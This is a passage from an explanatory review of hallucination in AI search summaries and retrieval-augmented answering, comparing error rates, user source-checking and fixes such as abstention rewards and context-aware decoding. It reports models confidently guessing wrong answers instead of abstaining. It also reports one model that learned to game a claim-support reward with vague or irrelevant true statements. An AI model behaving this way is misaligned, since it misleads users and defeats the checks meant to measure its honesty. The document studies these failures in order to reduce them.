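|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609, on SimpleQA questions | 9% | 33% of claims |
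| Xu and colleagues | 7,491, on trending searches | Not measured | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474, on health questions | 22% of 2,065 contained an error that physicians had warned against | About 43% of cited statements |

The rates in the last column differ partly because the studies compared claims with different texts. Oumi gave its judge only the fragments of each page that Google had highlighted, although the overview may have drawn on the rest of the page. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every page that an overview cited, except social media and video pages, which they could not read. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11% to about 5%. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier that was stricter than people, and their corrected estimate has a wide margin of error, from 31% to 55%.

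Oumi's comparison of two Gemini versions also needs a correction. The Decoder reports that 37% and 56% of correct answers lacked full support, but Webb gives these figures as shares of all answers. They come from only 158 questions that appeared in both rounds.

Even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect most users. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, the cited pages did not properly support 11% of claims. Each overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one that was not properly supported. If such claims were spread at random, that figure would be about 78%, so they must cluster in some answers. For a user who reads a whole overview, the 58% matters more than the rate per claim.

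The 22% for health covers only questions for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Overviews that made such a claim were about 13% of all 3,474, though the rest may contain errors that no physician anticipated. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews and agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. Among overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors, 28% still made a claim the physicians had warned against. A grader apparently finds more errors when told exactly what to look for, as with a reference answer.

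Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01, where 0 means none) between how well supported an overview was and how accurate it was, though they had expected better-supported overviews to be more accurate. Overviews without sources earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39%. Errors by the automatic graders could have hidden a weak relation. Still, developers can't assume that better citations will make answers more accurate, and users can't take the presence of links as a sign that an answer is right.

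### Do users check the sources?

Many of these errors would do little harm if users checked answers carefully, but they seem to do so rarely. *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published by Pew Research Center in 2025, used a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary.

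Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which suggests that the summaries are at least partly responsible for the gap between 8% and 15%. Part of the gap could have other causes, because searches that produce a summary may differ from those that do not.

Suppose Google shows a million overviews and 9% are false, as in Oumi's test. If people open a cited source for 1% of overviews, whether true or false, they will do so for about 900 of the 90,000 false ones. Some people may spot an error without clicking, or check the answer with another search, and Pew counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary. Readers who open a source may still miss the error.

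People report checking much more often than this. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time. Both results can be true, since someone who checks one answer in fifty does check some of the time. Surveys may also prompt people to give the responsible answer.

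People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated answers from nine assistants. Even with ChatGPT, whose references got the most attention, the students clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students can't represent the public, but they had more reason to check than most users do. GenQA's users would have had no sources to open, because it produces a single sentence without a citation.

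People may take more care when an error would have serious consequences. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to double-check. But they may find no sources to open. In the health study, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

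## Which changes to training or decoding reduce hallucination itself?

To give users fewer false answers, developers have to change the system. They can train the model with better examples or different rewards, give the retrieved passages more weight during decoding, or check the finished answer with a separate program. Each change addresses a particular cause of hallucination, so one that works well in one system may do little in another.

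| Change | Cause it addresses | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets that the input supports | Examples that teach the generator to add facts | None |
| Training guided by an automatic evaluator | Imitation of poor answers | None |
| Rewards that favour abstention over a wrong answer | Guessing when the generator lacks the fact | None |
| Contrastive decoding | Memory that overrides the passage | One or two more runs of the generator for every token |
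| Falling back to a quotation | Words that appear in no passage | Very little |
| Checking or repairing the finished answer | Unsupported statements of any origin | One or more runs of another model |

### Training targets that the input does not support

Each training example for a generator has a question, some input sentences and a target answer. The Bing queries came with written answers, but WQA, the voice-assistant dataset, had only sentences that annotators had marked as good. Hsu and colleagues therefore picked one good sentence at random as the target, removed it from the input, and replaced it with another candidate if they had one. Gabburo and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 without human labels. Their selector ranked the sentences for each question, and they used the top one as the target and the next few as the input.

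Removing the target from the input presumably stops the generator from learning only to copy it, but it may also teach the generator to hallucinate. If the target sentence gives Isaac Newton's dates of birth and death and the remaining sentences discuss gravity, the generator has to produce dates that its input doesn't contain. Many such examples would teach it to include specific facts from outside the passages. This is an inference from the procedure, and Hsu and colleagues did not measure the effect. It should be weaker where several sentences repeat the same fact, which is common in search results.

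An experiment without retrieved passages supports the same conclusion. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce correct answers to factual questions. On four test sets, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training on answers the model doesn't know encourages it to make things up. When they supplied retrieved passages, wrong answers rose less, from 54.1% to 58.9%, and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 41.1%.

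In their 2022 work, Gabburo and colleagues also multiplied the training loss, which is the penalty for predicting a target badly, by the selector's score for that target. The generator then learns less from sentences that probably don't answer the question. But the score doesn't measure whether the rest of the input supports the target, so a target that answers the question perfectly gets a high weight even if its facts appear nowhere else in the input. Discarding examples whose input doesn't support the target would be a more direct remedy, but it would shrink the training set.

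### Using the evaluator to train the generator

GAVA, the evaluator that compares an answer with several references, can also guide training. In 2023, Gabburo and colleagues tested three ways to do this, each starting from the same generator.

The simplest change is to filter generated answers and train on the best ones. The starting generator writes several answers to each training question, GAVA scores them from 0 to 1, and answers that score at least 0.9 become additional targets. Another version repeats the filtering in every pass through the training data, using the latest generator. It also pools the new answers with the retrieved sentences and the original target, then uses the highest-scoring text as the target and the next best as the input.

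The remaining version keeps the examples as they are and changes the loss:

new loss = (1 − *s*) × ordinary loss on the target

Here *s* is GAVA's score for the answer that the generator currently writes. If that answer scores 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1. If it scores 0.2, the weight is 0.8, so training concentrates on questions that the generator still answers badly. (The paper's introduction describes the weighting the other way round, but the formula and the later explanation agree with each other.)

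Human annotators then graded the answers, with these results:

| Training | WQA | Bing questions | Alexa users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 65.5% | 77.5% | Baseline |
| Filtering once | 86.8% | 87.7% | +8.55% |
| Filtering in every pass | 76.9% | 84.3% | +9.85% |
| Weighting the loss | 79.6% | 79.4% | +8.81% |

(The running text credits the gain of 9.85% to weighting, but the results table gives it to repeated filtering.)

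Here, reference-based grading is used to train the generator as well as to measure it. GAVA's scores determine which answers the generator learns to imitate, so the retrained system gives users different answers. All the extra work happens during training.

Stricter filtering seemed to improve accuracy. On the Bing questions, accuracy was 84.6% with a threshold of 0.5, which added 91,348 examples, and 87.7% with a threshold of 0.9, which added 69,557. The test had 1,000 questions, so part of that difference could be due to chance.

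The gains are in accuracy, and some may come from fewer irrelevant or incomplete answers rather than fewer hallucinations. An error that GAVA fails to detect can also become a training target. Asked for the population of Albany, Minnesota, the generator trained with repeated filtering answered, "The population was 2,662 at the 2010 census." Its input gave 2,662 as an estimate for 2017 and did not mention 2010. An evaluator that mainly checks for the right number could easily accept this sentence. Repeated filtering also removes the target from the input, which may encourage such additions, though one example can't show that it did.

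### Rewarding the generator for declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues traced the incentive to guess to scoring that treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer. Better examples don't remove that incentive, but reinforcement learning can change it directly because it adjusts a model according to rewards for its own answers.

*TruthRL* gives a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Suppose two of eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more probable. If five were right and two wrong, the average would be +0.375, and "I don't know" would become less probable. If the reward were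 instead +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, abstaining would never score higher than guessing.

Wei and colleagues trained models both ways on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. With retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B had these average results:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
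| Reward for correct answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| *TruthRL* | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

*TruthRL* gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the original model. The fairer comparison is with the same training under the simpler reward, against which *TruthRL* gave about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. For the other model in the study, Qwen 2.5 7B, it gave 10 fewer correct answers and 36 fewer wrong ones. A developer has to decide whether wrong answers do enough harm to justify losing some correct ones.

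On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, *TruthRL* declined to answer 84.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer 15.5% of the time. Models trained only to give correct answers were wrong on nearly all of these questions.

The reward for abstaining sets how cautious the model becomes. If it is *r*, answering pays off on average when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, the dataset they had used for training:

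| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to justify an answer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only 1.1 correct ones. Raising it again to +0.5 avoided 3.6 more wrong answers but lost another 6.1 correct ones, so beyond some point, extra caution mostly withholds correct answers.

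An older method relabels the training data to teach the model to say "I don't know". The developer samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is correct, makes "I don't know" the target answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests without passages, this cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also cut correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. *TruthRL* produced 12.9% wrong answers and 18.6% correct ones.

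All these rewards and results depend on whether the answer is correct, so *TruthRL* addresses factual errors but not necessarily unsupported statements.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, graded answers against web pages instead of a reference. A judge model reads the whole response together with extracts from the pages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer, and a model could get a perfect score by never answering. To prevent this, training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

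objective = average reward − *β* × distance from the original model

When *β* was too small, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies. With a suitable *β*, Qwen3-8B changed as follows on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice questions). The correct shares and the original model's abstentions were calculated from the published error and accuracy rates.

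| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

After training, the model gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions on PopQA. The abstract gives the reductions in wrong answers, 44.4 and 21.7, as percentages, but they are percentage points. When Chen and colleagues told the model to make its best guess every time, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

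The method also worked on longer texts. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. An alternative reward based on the share of claims with support also reduced errors, but the model learned to increase it with true statements that were vague or irrelevant. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how good its responses seem, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with this reward, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

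Across ten tests of other abilities, the all-or-nothing reward left the average almost unchanged, at 62.2 compared with 61.6. This result looks slightly better than it should, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%. Checking each response in one step was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately, but training still used eight high-end graphics processors.

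These experiments tested the model's recall, since it answered without any passages. The judge also checked only for contradictions, so it didn't penalize invented details that the web pages didn't mention.

Leading commercial models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) lists rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) lists a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

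A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so the score has to be read together with the number of correct answers. The firm's test, AA-Omniscience, measures recall of facts, not answering from passages, so a model that rarely guesses from memory could still misread a document.

### Making the generator follow its passages

A generator may have the right passage and still give an outdated answer from memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, addressed this with context-aware decoding, which needs no training. The generator computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the passages and once without them. Decoding then favours the tokens that the passages made more probable:

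*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *q*, *C*) × [*p*(*y* | *q*, *C*) / *p*(*y* | *q*)]^*α*

Here *y* is the next token, *q* the question and *C* the retrieved text, and both probabilities also depend on the words already written. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Setting *α* = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger *α* gives the retrieved text more influence.

Suppose a user asks who the men's World Cup champions are, and the passage describes Spain's victory in 2026. The generator's training data predates that final. With invented probabilities, and each name counted as one token, the method works like this:

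| Next token | Without the passage | With the passage | Adjusted, *α* = 0.5 | Adjusted, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Spain | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Another token | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For *α* = 1, "Spain" gets 0.40²/0.05 = 3.2 before rescaling, and "Argentina" gets 0.50²/0.80 ≈ 0.31. The passage had raised the probability of "Spain" eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40, but "Argentina" was still more probable at 0.50. The adjustment makes "Spain" the most probable token.

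The division can also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token with a probability of 0.001 with the passage and 0.0000001 without it would score 0.001²/0.0000001 = 10, more than "Spain". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that these decoders therefore need to limit which tokens they consider, for example to those the generator already gives a high enough probability.

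Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions in which someone has replaced the answer in each passage with another name. An answer counts as correct if it repeats the replacement. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The larger of two FLAN-T5 models already followed passages well, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. With the original passages, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the same FLAN-T5 model's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

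In NQ-Swap the passage is false, so a higher score means the model repeats more false statements. This is a reasonable way to measure how closely a model follows the passage, but following it more closely reduces factual errors only if the passages are right.

It can also strengthen a misreading of a correct passage. In the Harlow Bridge example, the generator confuses 1931, when work began, with 1934, when the bridge opened. Suppose that after the word "in", it gives these years probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 with the passage and equal probabilities without it. With *α* = 1, the ratio becomes 0.25 to 0.16, so the false year rises to about 61% and the true one falls to 39%, ignoring other years. Both dates come from the passage, and the method does not favor the one that answers the question. For the same reason, it would probably not have stopped the system from attributing a pope's birth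 date to Gregory of Tours.

Later methods try to avoid damaging answers that were already right. One called AdaCAD makes the adjustment stronger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, instead changed the comparison. Removing the passage, they point out, also removes the instruction to use it. They separate the two effects by running the generator with the normal prompt, with the instruction reversed so that it says to ignore the passage, and with an unrelated passage in place of the real one. Each token's score is

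ℓ + *γ*_D × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + *γ*_E × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

where ℓ is the logarithm of its probability under the normal prompt, ℓ_D the same with the reversed instruction, and ℓ_E with the unrelated passage. They set *γ*_D to 1.0 and *γ*_E to 0.5. The instruction gets more weight because reversing it matters mainly when the passage and the memory disagree. When the passages agreed with the model's memory, its effect on the probabilities was 59% smaller, while the effect of swapping the passage was only 31% smaller.

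Lee and colleagues compared the methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the answers match those in the passages:

| Decoding method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 67.4 | 75.5 |

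Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory and lost 2.1 points on the rest. On these figures, it improves the overall score only if the passage contradicts the model's memory in more than about a fifth of questions. The newer method improved scores on both kinds of question, but where there was no contradiction it still turned 3.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding.

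It also helped only modestly when the passages lacked the answer. The share of correct "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still answered half of the questions they should have declined. This method runs the generator three times for every token, and context-aware decoding runs it twice. Both need access to the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

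### Copying, composing and falling back to a quotation

A generator that mostly copies its input, as BART tended to do, has fewer chances to hallucinate than one that writes its own wording, as T5 did. Hsu and colleagues do not name the settings that largely removed T5's hallucinations or report a hallucination rate, so other developers can't easily reproduce the fix.

Copying from the input can also produce bad answers. When Gabburo and colleagues asked one of their generators which layer is responsible for the earth's magnetic field, it copied the input sentence "The outer core is liquid iron." That sentence is true but doesn't answer the question, although another input sentence did.

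In *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the two approaches. Their system, also built at Amazon, read 100 passages and generated a short answer. On Natural Questions, 6.2% of its answers did not appear word for word in any passage, and on TriviaQA, 11.2% did not. One answer was "guitar-electric transmission", where the passage had "turbo-electric transmission". Another gave the number of Cracker Barrel restaurants in the United States as 639, a figure from the training data, although the newer passage gave 645.

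If a generated answer appears nowhere in the retrieved passages, Xu and colleagues' system replaces it with a quotation from them. While the generator writes, a mechanism called cross-attention gives each word of the input a weight. The words with the most weight at the answer's first and last tokens usually mark the start and end of the matching phrase in a passage, and the system quotes that phrase.

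They tested this on questions whose passages contained the right answer. For their largest model, with extra training to make the attention weights point to the answer, these shares of answers exactly matched a reference:

| What the system returned | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| The generated answer | 59.18% | 80.03% |
| A quotation every time | 55.72% | 76.10% |
| The generated answer, or nothing if it was not in the passages | 58.87% | 76.60% |
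| The generated answer, or a quotation if it was not in the passages | 59.55% | 80.52% |

The fallback removed every answer that was not in the passages and slightly raised accuracy, but it needed the extra training. Without that training, the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 79.42% to 77.81%.

Xu and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if no passage contains its exact wording. Deleting these answers lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.4 points, so at least 3.4% of the generated answers were correct according to the reference but counted as hallucinations.

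Their method is "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the answer's words appear somewhere in the passages. The pope's birth date also appeared in a passage, so the answer about Gregory of Tours would have passed this check. The method also suits answers of a few words, but GenQA writes full sentences, and a good one often combines words in an order found in no passage.

### Checking the answer after generation

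The remaining methods change the system around the generator. They can stop false answers from reaching users, but they don't make the generator less likely to write them. They don't require access to the generator's internals, so they suit developers who rent a model from another company.

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, tested whether such a check should come before or after the answer. In a check beforehand, the language model judges whether the passages contain an answer to the question. In a check afterward, a model judges whether the passages support the answer the generator gave. A model with fewer than a billion parameters did the checking for generators with up to 10 billion.

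The table combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, averaged over three datasets. Precision is the share of accepted answers that the passages support. Recall is the share of answerable questions for which the system produces and accepts a supported answer. The table also includes systems with no separate check, in which the generator was instructed to reply that it didn't know if the passages lacked the answer.

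| Generator | Told to decline | Checked before answering | Checked after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 69.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 72.3 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Checking the answer after generation worked best each time, which makes sense because a generator can misuse relevant passages. But the larger models did nearly as well when the prompt simply told them to decline. For those models, the main advantage of a separate check is that it gives a score, so a developer can require stronger evidence for medical questions than for trivia.

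Filice and colleagues also tried replacing rejected answers with ones the model generated without the passages. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, this improved the larger Llama model's accuracy by 10.4% when the check came after the answer and by 7.4% when it came before. Only half of the BioASQ questions had passages containing the answer. On the other two datasets, where more than 80% did, most models gained little or nothing.

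Letting the model fall back on its memory can make more answers true, but those answers have no retrieved source to support them. A developer who wants users to be able to check a source would have to withhold rejected answers instead. Filice and colleagues studied only short factual questions, where an answer is either supported or not. A longer answer can be partly supported, and rejecting all of it would discard the supported parts.

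An even earlier check can block questions that the document collection doesn't cover. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that needs little compute and compares the question with the collection before the system generates anything. This would stop a COVID-19 assistant from answering questions on unrelated subjects, but it is less suited to COVID-19 questions whose answers aren't in the collection.

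A system can repair the faulty parts of longer answers. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged. They split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model judged whether the source supported each one. If the source probably didn't support a claim, the system deleted it, replaced it with a sentence from the source, or had another model rewrite it. A rewrite had to pass a further check for new names, dates and numbers. If the rewrite failed, the system tried a source sentence and then deletion.

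In one generated summary, a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three automatic judges then looked for hallucinations in the original and repaired answers. The table shows how many percentage points each repair took off the share of answers that a judge considered faulty:

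| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.19 | 26.09 | 4.26 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.66 | 22.27 | 2.84 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.38 | 20.85 | 1.53 |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion first and rewriting last, but the size of the benefit depended almost entirely on the judge. Rewriting reduced hallucination by 28.38 points according to one judge and by 1.53 according to another, although both evaluated the same answers. A developer's conclusion about whether rewriting was worthwhile could therefore have depended on which judge they used.

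The lowest figures reflect Gemma's strictness as a judge more than the quality of the repairs. Gemma flagged hallucinations in 97.7% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so its scores could show little improvement. The other two judges were also too strict, flagging 74.4% and 78.4% of the clean answers.

The system's own checking was too strict as well. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but the annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. It therefore edited 83.5% of the clean answers in the sample. The detector had also missed 203 faulty answers in the full test set, which were left unchanged.

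Keeping more text does not guarantee a better answer. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence calling its menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence had support in the source but was about something else, and it still counted as a success on the measure of retained text. No people rated the repaired answers for usefulness, so the study doesn't show whether readers would prefer a shorter answer with fewer errors or a fuller one with more errors.
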